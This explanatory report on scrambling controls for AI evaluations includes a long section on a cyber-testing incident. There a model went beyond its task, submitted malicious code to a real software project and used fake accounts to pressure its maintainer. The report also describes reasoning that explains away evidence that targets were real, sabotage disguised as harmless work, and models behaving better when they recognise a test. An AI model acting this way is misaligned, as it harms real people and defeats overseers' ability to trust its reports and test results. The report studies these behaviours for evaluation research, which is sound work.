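Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities make a related distinction in a *Nature* paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. They define moral performance as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations. The paper argues that competence matters for predicting a model's future behavior, deciding how far the public should trust it, and judging whether to describe it in moral terms at all.

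The distinction between moral performance and moral competence parallels the one between memorized patterns and abstract competence. Many tests do not try to draw it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models can match human judgments. A model that has read many discussions of a dilemma could match them by repeating the usual verdict.

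The trolley problem is probably the best-known dilemma of this kind. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever, which diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Many people say they would pull the lever. In a scrambled version, the five are standing safely on a bridge above the track. Pulling the lever would kill one person and save nobody, so a model that still pulls it has probably responded to the familiar story. As with the altered riddles, the model's explanation is better evidence than its choice. If it writes that it is sacrificing one person to save five, it is relying on a detail of the original that the new version removed.

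The same method applies to real decisions that people might hand to a model. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's co-authors works, gives the example of allocating organ transplants. Suppose a model choosing between two patients picks the one with the better chance of survival in 90 of 100 runs. If the tester swaps the patients' names, the model should pick the same medical case about as often. If the tester instead swaps their chances of survival, the model should switch to the other patient. Both results are necessary, because a shift of 70 percentage points after swapping the chances of survival means little if swapping the names alone shifts the choice by 60.

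An April 2026 paper, summarised in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, found that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it tells users what they want to hear. "Is this contract fair?" and "I think this contract is fair" should get the same assessment of the contract. If a sycophancy test uses only one of these phrasings, its result may not hold for the other.

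### Replaying a real attack

The most detailed experiment with changed facts began with an accident in July 2026, when UK AISI was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, under conditions that its *Incident Report* describes as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

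During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas". It may have attacked because it took them for simulated characters in the exercise. If so, evidence that the maintainer was a real person should have stopped it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. On a long task, a model's earlier work eventually exceeds the amount of text it can process, so software replaces that work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. Then they made up to 16 more edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

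The researchers ran two kinds of trial from each edited summary. In the first, Mythos 5 continued its task for up to 50 turns while another model generated realistic responses to its commands. In the second, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was out of scope. They ran the first kind of trial 225 times, with 25 trials using no edits and 25 using each even number of edits from 2 to 16.

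The edits changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behaviour. With about four edits, it began to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued attacking or prepared an attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate of either is very likely above 88%.

In a further edit, the researchers added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, and Mythos 5 then continued in only 3 of 25 runs, down from 25. Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that the model continued at all. The drop also shows that Mythos 5 could change course in response to its notes, but the facts that made the attack wrong had not been enough to stop it without a direct prohibition.

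The comparison is imperfect because the prohibition was more prominent than the 16 edits, which may have helped. The prohibition had its own section at the end and repeated that the targets were real and out of scope, while the edits were scattered through long technical notes. The notes also still listed ways of continuing the attack among the next steps, so a model that read the notes as a plan to follow could have treated the new facts as background. In an ordinary test, the tester would state the limits in the instructions at the start. Still, Mythos 5 used the same facts correctly when someone asked about them, so it was able to find them.

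### Asking a model and watching it

Mythos 5 would have scored fairly well on a dilemma test that only asked questions. The gap between its answers and its actions resembles Holding and Reynolds' finding that chess players with equal recall chose moves of different quality. Testing whether a model knows that an action is harmful does not measure whether it will refrain from that action.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed the gap, often continuing to attack in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. The six included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

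This result depends on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models (Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5) instead of six. A question about harming a real person may make a model more cautious, which could explain part of the gap in the other three.

It may also lead a model to reason about something it would otherwise have ignored. When models continued the attack, they mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. If a model's reasoning leaves out the consequences, the model can attack without contradicting that reasoning.

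UK AISI had seen a different mismatch in April 2026, in tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. In some of these tests, the model's previous work already contained reasoning about sabotage. UK AISI reports that when Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match its actions in 65% of cases. For example, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. The figure was 5% to 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know what causes the difference.

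### Explaining the evidence away

Changing a fact in a scenario works as a control only if the model accepts the new fact. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons did not support this. They compiled 15 types of invalid justification. The most common, in 90% of the answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. In 12% of answers, Mythos 5 cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial, although the date was correct.

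All the clearly invalid justifications favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they became more frequent as an attack went on. In the 25 runs with all 16 edits, the researchers repeated their questions after each turn, and Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with its task.

New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. Claude Opus 5 reviewed what Mythos 5 had learned from its commands in each run. In 18 runs, it judged that the results counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged them neutral in 6 runs and supportive of a link in 1. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They call the evidence for this cause indirect because they don't know the details of the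 training.

It is therefore not enough for a tester to check at the start of a long task that a model has understood a changed fact. Wu and colleagues could check that GPT-4 knew where the swapped chess pieces stood and then ask for a quick judgement. But an agent that works for dozens of turns can reason its way to rejecting what it understood at the start.

### A hundred new scenarios

The replay tested many versions of one incident, so the behaviour might have depended on something specific to that incident. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore gave eight models 100 other simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a cybersecurity task with a specified target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

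| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not going through with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
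| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 attempted the same kind of attack in most runs, with different targets and stories, so the attack in July was not a reaction to one unusual situation.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, in the last two rows, both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would run into difficulties. An easier scenario could therefore raise GPT-5.5's score and leave Opus 5.5's at zero. If a surface rewrite accidentally removed an obstacle, any resulting rise in the score would look like evidence that GPT-5.5's good behaviour depended on familiar wording. The 8% for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because its reasoning reached the length limit in 153 of 200 runs.

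### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It can be enough to make a model act correctly in a test of behaviour, so it matters more there than in a test of ability, where the model still has to find the answer. After reading the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that models which suspected an alignment test generally did not attack.

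The signs of a test are themselves familiar structure, which undermines the removal premise. A tester can replace every name in a scenario and still leave a situation that a model has often met in tests: a tempting shortcut, a clear reason not to take it, and nobody watching. In the dental scenario, the agent needs the opportunity to delete the X-rays and the information that no other copy exists, but these details also most suggest a test. The tester can't remove this residual structure without changing the task, so the removal and preservation premises conflict.

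Models increasingly notice that a scenario may be an alignment test. In the runs on the 100 scenarios where the researchers examined its reasoning, Mythos 5 raised this possibility 2% of the time. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less and raised the possibility of a test much more often.

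When a model suspects a test in nearly every run, a low rate of bad behaviour is weak evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Suppose it voices suspicion in 290 of 300 runs and never misbehaves. A model that misbehaved in a fifth of the runs where it voiced no suspicion would still have about an 11% chance of behaving well in all 10 of them. Those 10 are also not a random sample, since they may be the least tempting scenarios, and the model may have suspected a test in some of them without writing it down.

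The newer models' results may have improved because better training made them less willing to attack, or because they became better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which it was. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they cannot confidently credit the improvement to alignment. Both explanations could be true, and counting attacks in tests that models can recognise doesn't show how much each contributed.

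A model's silence about testing is only weak evidence that it doesn't suspect a test. In April 2026, UK AISI found that every model in its sabotage tests could reliably tell the test scenarios from real deployment data when prompted to do so. The models had the information to make this distinction, whether or not they made it unprompted. Researchers look for such suspicions in a model's written reasoning, but this kind of monitoring may become less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

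### Simulated targets and odd-looking scrambles

A model that suspects it is in a simulation may do things it would not do if it thought its actions had real consequences, which would make the test overstate the danger. Suspecting an alignment test can have the opposite effect, because the model may behave better than usual when it thinks someone is checking its conduct.

In 89% of its runs on the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements in 24% of runs and the other models in fewer than 10%. Because of Astra's statements, Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replay, but they point out that its attacks broke the limits of its task even if nothing was real.

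A scramble can create these suspicions by making a scenario look strange. Suppose a model deletes the only copy of a folder in 40% of runs. The tester then adds a clumsy memo explaining how much the owner would suffer from the loss, and the rate halves to 20%. It looks as if the model cares about the owner. But suppose the memo also raised the share of runs in which the model suspected a test from 10% to 55%, and that it never deletes the folder when it is suspicious. The rates in the remaining runs are

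40 / 90 = 44% without the memo, and 20 / 45 = 44% with it.

The memo made the model more suspicious and had no other effect.

The edits in the replay could have seemed odd in the same way, since an agent's working notes seldom stress that its targets are real people. If the edits had made Mythos 5 suspect an alignment test, it would probably have attacked less, but it didn't. Suspecting a simulation could have kept it attacking, but in only 9% of these runs did it consider whether its tool results were simulated, too few to explain an attack in every run.

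Careful rewriting of the text may still leave signs of testing elsewhere. In another experiment from April 2026, UK AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and tried to hide where the agent was. UK AISI reports that the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

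Models also mistake real situations for tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude models to real systems. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and broke into them. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. They therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that its surroundings are not real.

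## How to build and analyse a scrambling control

Building a scrambling control takes nine steps:

1. State the competence that the test should measure.
2. List the familiar structure at every level, from single words to the whole arrangement.
3. Choose a task-preserving transformation that removes it.
4. Use a program to certify the answers to both versions.
5. Scramble the same items to several degrees.
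6. Add an answer-changing edit.
7. Match the versions in length, number of steps and encoding.
8. Give both versions to reference solvers, meaning people, programs or models with known competence or exposure.
9. Fix the analysis before anyone sees a score.

The worked example below is a planning test based on Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle.

### The competence and the familiar structure

The competence being tested is the ability to turn a set of rules, a starting situation and a goal into a valid sequence of actions, whatever the objects and actions are called. Any valid plan counts, because finding the shortest one is a separate, harder ability.

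Models have probably met Blocksworld in textbooks, papers and earlier tests, so a lot of it is familiar.

| Level | What is familiar | What the test does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Elements | Words such as "block", "stack" and "table" | Replaces them with random strings |
| Composition | Four actions and, in PlanBench, three to five blocks | Keeps the actions but uses 6 to 12 blocks |
| Small groups | Taking a block off a stack and putting it on the table | Leaves this in place and targets it with an edit |
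| Overall arrangement | The shape of the rules | Restates the rules using opposite facts |
| Context | The puzzle's name and the published prompt | Leaves out the name and uses a new prompt for both versions |

Testers can easily overlook the context around a problem. For example, Corrêa and colleagues' prompt names the type of problem in its first sentence, so a tester who reuses it has to change the name there as well as in the rules.

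### The scramble and its certificate

The control replaces every name with a random string, using a new set of strings for each problem. A plan for the plain version then translates word for word into a plan for the scrambled one.

Renaming doesn't change the form of the rules, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could recognise Blocksworld from that alone. A second change makes this harder by having the rules record whether a block is covered, instead of whether it is clear (has nothing on top of it). An action that required a clear block now requires one that is not covered, so every plan that worked before still works. However, people often find negative conditions harder to follow, so this change may itself make the task more difficult.

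The tester generates 500 new problems and solves them with a planning program. To certify the answers, the tester translates each plan into the scrambled names and checks it against the scrambled rules with VAL, the plan checker that Corrêa and colleagues used. This catches errors such as an action that kept its old name in one place. VAL also scores the models' answers, so a model gets credit for any valid plan.

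Grading with such a program, where one exists, is safer than grading with a language model. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that entered the International Mathematical Olympiad and used models to judge its own proofs. The models gave credit for its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each proof one point out of seven.

### Degrees of scrambling

The same 500 problems appear in four versions. The first is plain, the second renames the actions, the third renames everything, and the fourth also reverses the facts. Each version includes the changes in the one before it, so a drop in performance from one version to the next is probably due to the change added at that step.

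The tester should also measure how much familiar structure each version removes. Counting changed characters, as Golsefid did for maths problems, would be misleading, since renaming can alter nearly all the text while leaving the puzzle recognisable. A better measure is how often the model can name the puzzle when asked. The tester should ask this in separate runs, because the question might prompt the model to look for a known puzzle.

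### An edit that breaks the usual plan

Corrêa and colleagues noticed that Gemini often solved Blocksworld problems by a well-known method, putting every block on the table and then building the goal from scratch. The answer-changing edit should make this method fail.

Suppose a blue block stands on an orange one, a red block stands alone, and the goal is to have orange on blue. The usual plan is to pick up the blue block, put it on the table, pick up the orange block and stack it on the blue one. The edited rules forbid putting the blue block on the table, so the solver has to put it on the red block before stacking the orange block on the blue one. Both plans take four actions, so the edit doesn't make the solution longer.

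The plan validator VAL can count plans that may have been remembered, by rechecking each failed plan under the old rules. A plan that passes this second check doesn't account for the edit, but the solver may have overlooked the new rule rather than recalled an old plan. Making the same edit in the renamed versions helps distinguish these causes. Recall should cause more of these errors in the plain version, where the puzzle is most familiar, while carelessness should cause about as many in each version.

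Impossible problems are best left out of this count, because recognising them seems to be a separate skill. In Golsefid's study, the four models flagged 92% to 95% of maths problems that lacked essential information, but three of them flagged only 7% or 8% of problems with an impossible premise.

### Length, steps and encoding

Renaming doesn't change the number of actions in a plan, but random strings usually use more tokens than ordinary words. The tester can offset this by giving the plain version longer names, such as "take-block-off-stack". Both versions should have the same layout, worked examples and output limit. The tester counts unfinished answers as failures but reports them separately.

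These measures deal with only some of the causes besides missing competence that can lower a scrambled score. Reference solvers help with the rest.

### The difference of falls

The main estimate is the model's fall minus the reference solver's fall:

estimate = (M₀ − M₁) − (R₀ − R₁),

where M is the model's score, R is the reference solver's score, 0 marks the plain version and 1 the scrambled one.

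The estimate depends on the reference solver. In Corrêa and colleagues' experiment, renaming lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 17.8 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.3, but did not lower the score of the planning program Scorpion Maidu. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 is therefore 17.8 points with Scorpion Maidu as the reference and 12.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Renaming can't affect a planning program, so another language model is a better guide to how much harder random strings make a problem. But that model may also depend on familiar names, in which case the comparison underestimates the tested model's dependence on them. Results for one type of problem can also be erratic. On 45 problems about collecting and using spanners, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 in plain wording and 41 after renaming.

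A third useful reference is a program that looks up the most similar published problem and returns that problem's plan. The drop in its score after scrambling shows how large a drop pure recall would produce on these items, much as CHREST did for chess.

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) compare scores on a well-known test with scores on a similar one, which can be a reworded version, a set of new items of the same kind or a different test of the same ability. Using 20 reference models and a random guesser, they fit a curve that predicts a model's score on the well-known test from its score on the other. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison test, for which the curve predicts 37% on the well-known one. The model scores 72%, so they estimate that 35 points come from contamination.

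In a check on models deliberately trained on test items, the method detected 98% of those whose gains did not extend to new items, while the best alternative detected 71%. However, if all the reference models have learned the same puzzles, those puzzles look easy on the curve, and the method does not detect the shared familiarity.

### Points, shares and odds

Testers can measure a fall in percentage points, as a share of the original score or in log-odds. The odds of a score p are p / (1 − p), so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. When the chess players of Gobet and Waters went from game positions to ordinary random ones, the grandmasters' recall fell from 83.7% to 18.3%. In log-odds, this is

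ln(0.837 / 0.163) − ln(0.183 / 0.817) = 1.636 + 1.496 ≈ 3.13.

| Group | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the first score | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 65.4 | 78% | 3.13 |
| Masters and experts | 44.3 | 72% | 2.05 |
| Moderate to strong club players | 41.0 | 74% | 2.01 |
| Weak club players | 27.8 | 69% | 1.56 |

Grandmasters' scores fell more than those of weak club players on every scale. Their fall was 2.4 times as large in points and twice as large in log-odds, but only 1.1 times as large when measured as a share of their score. The order of the two middle groups depends on the scale, because masters and experts lost more points than the stronger club players but a smaller share of their score.

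The same thing can happen with AI models. If one model falls from 95% to 90% and another from 60% to 52%, the second loses more percentage points, but the first loses more than twice as much in log-odds.

Each scale is based on a different assumption about how scrambling adds difficulty. Points are the right scale if scrambling lowers every score by the same amount. Shares are right if it adds an independent obstacle that every solver overcomes equally often. Log-odds are right if it divides every solver's odds of success by the same number. Testers seldom know which assumption holds, so they should choose one scale in advance and report the others as well.

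They can largely avoid the problem by choosing a reference solver with the same plain score as the model. If two solvers have the same plain score, the one with the lower scrambled score has fallen further on all three scales. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have nearly equal plain scores.

### How many problems

Suppose a model solves only the plain version of 8% of the problems and only the scrambled version of 3%. Its score falls by 5 points. Each problem contributes a loss, a gain or no change, so the standard error of the fall, its typical chance error, is

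√[(0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05²) / n],

where n is the number of problems. This comes to about 3.3 points with 100 problems and 1.5 points with 500. The 95% range for the true fall is therefore from −1.4 to 11.4 points in the smaller test, which includes no fall at all, and from 2.1 to 7.9 in the larger one.

Much of this precision comes from comparing each problem with its own scrambled version. If the scores of 80% and 75% came from separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be 5.9 points with 100 problems per set and 2.6 points with 500. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends paired comparisons because they give a more sensitive test from the same amount of data.

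A test should also be large enough to detect the effect the tester cares about. The required number of problems, in the form given by Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / fall².

The two constants correspond to the usual significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. In this example, n is 7.85 × 0.1075 / 0.0025, or about 340 problems. Kotawala warns that some common calculators are designed for unpaired tests and that a natural way of adapting their output gives only half the number needed.

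The number of questions needed depends heavily on how often results differ between the two versions. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), two methods answered the same 200 questions. One alone was right on 18 questions and the other alone on 17. With that much disagreement, the test could reliably detect only a difference of 8.3 percentage points or more.

Five scrambled versions of each of 100 problems give less information than 500 separate problems, because a model that fails one version will often fail the others. If the changes in score for versions of the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 items give about as much information as 500 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 167, separate problems. Kotawala found a similar effect in MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The test was too small to reliably detect four of the nine gaps between neighbouring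 models in the top ten. That number rose to six when Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions in the same subject.

The reference solver's results are also subject to chance error. If they vary as much as the model's results and independently of them, the standard error of the difference between the model's fall and the solver's is about 2.1 points with 500 problems, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 675 problems.

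### Fixing the analysis

Before running any model, the tester should write down the scale, the number of problems, the reference solvers, how to treat unfinished answers, and the smallest difference that would matter. This plan should also name the structure that each change removes, so that nobody can redefine that structure to suit the scores.

Problem writers can record how hard they expect their problems to be. The mathematicians who contributed to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a set of ten research problems for AI systems, had to register a statement in advance about the novelty of the proof and the difficulty of the problem. In a scrambling control, the problem writers can likewise predict how many points a competent solver would lose.

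### Newly written problems

Instead of scrambling an old problem, a tester can write a new one, as contests do every year. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* scored 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required, with full marks on four of the six problems. Because the problems were new, it couldn't have remembered their solutions. But the result doesn't show how far the system relied on standard contest techniques, because there were no less familiar versions of the problems to compare against.

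Comparing old contests with new ones doesn't solve this, since the new problems may be harder. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model with training data up to July 2024 on the AIME competition. The model solved 58.5% of the problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% of those from 2025. It failed 2025 problems only when it never finished reasoning, even though the lower score looks like a sign of memorization. When it did finish, it solved all of the 2025 problems and 90.3% of the older ones.

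When the model didn't finish a problem, it still gave the right answer 6.6% of the time on older problems, but never on problems from 2025. The paper takes this as a sign of partly memorized answers. With only 19 unfinished problems from 2025, though, a true rate of 6.6% would produce no correct answers about 27% of the time.

It can also be hard to establish that a problem was new to a model. *ScienceArena* (2026) compared the release dates of models with the dates of science olympiads. For the 2025 contests, it found one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that was clearly released before the exams. It was released on 17 June, and the chemistry and physics exams were on 10 July and 21 July. The model scored just above the gold-medal level in both.

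### Searching and controlling the training data

When developers publish their training data, a researcher can search it for the test items. Spiesberger and colleagues searched parts of Olmo 3's data and found no duplicates of the MuSR reasoning stories, but at least one duplicate for about 76% of the CodeForces programming problems. Such a search can trace what a model saw, which a scramble can't. But it misses some duplicates, and this one covered only a 1% sample of the data from the first stage of training. Easier CodeForces problems were also more likely to have a duplicate, so comparing duplicated problems with the rest would confound familiarity with difficulty.

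Training models on known data removes this confusion. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three small models on 10,000 examples, then repeated the training with 500 of the examples replaced by reworded duplicates of half the MuSR items. On the other half of MuSR, the versions trained with duplicates scored between 9.9 and 11.4 points higher than those trained without them. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the version without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% late in training.

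This design gives the strongest evidence that exposure causes higher scores, but it is practical only for small models, like the chess network trained without certain boards.

### A problem nobody had solved

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the maximum stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing ever larger sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for one fixed ε. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) verified and simplified the proof. Their ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed ε above zero is enough to refute the conjecture.

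The model could not have produced the proof by recognising a known solution, because there was none. No scrambling control can rule this out, since every scrambled problem has an original with a known solution that a model might still recognise. Most experts also believed the conjecture, so repeating the prevailing opinion would have led the model to the wrong answer.

The proof doesn't show how much the model depends on familiar material. Many of the ideas were already in the literature, though the model added at least one new one, the use of number systems of ever higher degree. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians, suspects that an expert would have needed only a few short hints to find much of the argument. He thinks AI has an advantage on problems like this because it has encyclopaedic knowledge and can spend time on ideas that seem unlikely to work.

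One success also gives little information about how often the model succeeds on comparable problems. A scrambling control measures the success rate across many items and shows which kind of structure the solver needs. A model could find a new proof by combining known techniques and still make mistakes in a renamed puzzle, so the two kinds of evidence can support different conclusions.

*First Proof Second Batch* lies between the two. Its problems were new research questions, and it counted failures as well as successes. In preliminary tests in April 2026, leading models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of the ten problems within 30 minutes. A set of ten is enough to show a large change between model generations but not a small one.

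### How published scrambles age

A scramble becomes familiar once it is public. The version of Blocksworld with misleading words has been online since 2022, along with explanations of what the words stand for. A model trained on those pages may already know that "harmony" means an empty hand. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) still tested models on an already public set of 600 Blocksworld problems and on a disguised version of the puzzle.

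Generated items take longer to become familiar to models. A program can produce as many planning problems as the tester wants and give each one new names, so a model can't recall the answer to any of them. But the generator itself can become familiar. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) used PlanBench's public generator to make 9,132 Blocksworld tasks, and kept 30% for testing and the rest for training. A model trained this way may learn patterns that fit everything the generator produces, and its score on new items from the same generator would not reveal this. The gains on MuSR items that the model wasn't trained on show that such learning happens.

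Testers can keep the problems secret, but *Soohak* (2026), a set of research-level maths questions, notes that this makes a test less transparent and reproducible, even though the test lasts longer. Running a secret test on a commercial model also reveals the problems to the company that operates the model. The contributors to *First Proof Second Batch* could therefore try their problems on AI systems only in a setting that retained no data.

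As a compromise, the tester can publish the generator and an old set of items but keep one type of transformation private, such as the reversal of facts in the Blocksworld example. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the private items lets the tester prove later that nobody changed them after seeing the scores. The tester can also give each new model both a published scramble and a fresh one of the same type and difficulty. If the model does better on the published items, the gap estimates how familiar they have become.
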